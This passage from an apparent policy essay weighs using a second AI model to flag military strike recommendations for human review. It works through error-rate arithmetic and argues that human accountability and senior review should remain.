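The last objection is that a model can't be held responsible. It can't stand trial or explain itself to a bereaved family, and the states negotiating in Geneva have agreed in draft that responsibility can't pass to machines. Supporters of a second model can answer that the commander who relies on it remains responsible, as with any other equipment. If an available automatic check catches errors that tired officers miss, the duty to verify targets arguably requires a commander to use it. This is a good argument for adding the check, but not for letting it replace the person who answers for the strike.

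A reasonable compromise would let the second model hold files for human review but never approve them. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations were bad, as before, and the two models shared no errors, the second would hold about 27 of the bad ones. If it also held 4 percent of the good ones, people would have 66 files to examine. At half an hour each, that would take 33 hours, which three people could manage in one shift, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. If those people approved held files as often as Yan's participants did, about 12 of the 27 bad targets would still go ahead. Together with the three that the model missed, that would leave half of the original errors.

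The other 934 files would get little or no human attention. That might still be safer than the hurried approvals it replaced, but the military should admit that software checked those targets and that a person approved only the procedure. Such a system is hard to tell apart from an autonomous weapon, so it should go through the senior review that the Pentagon requires for many such weapons.
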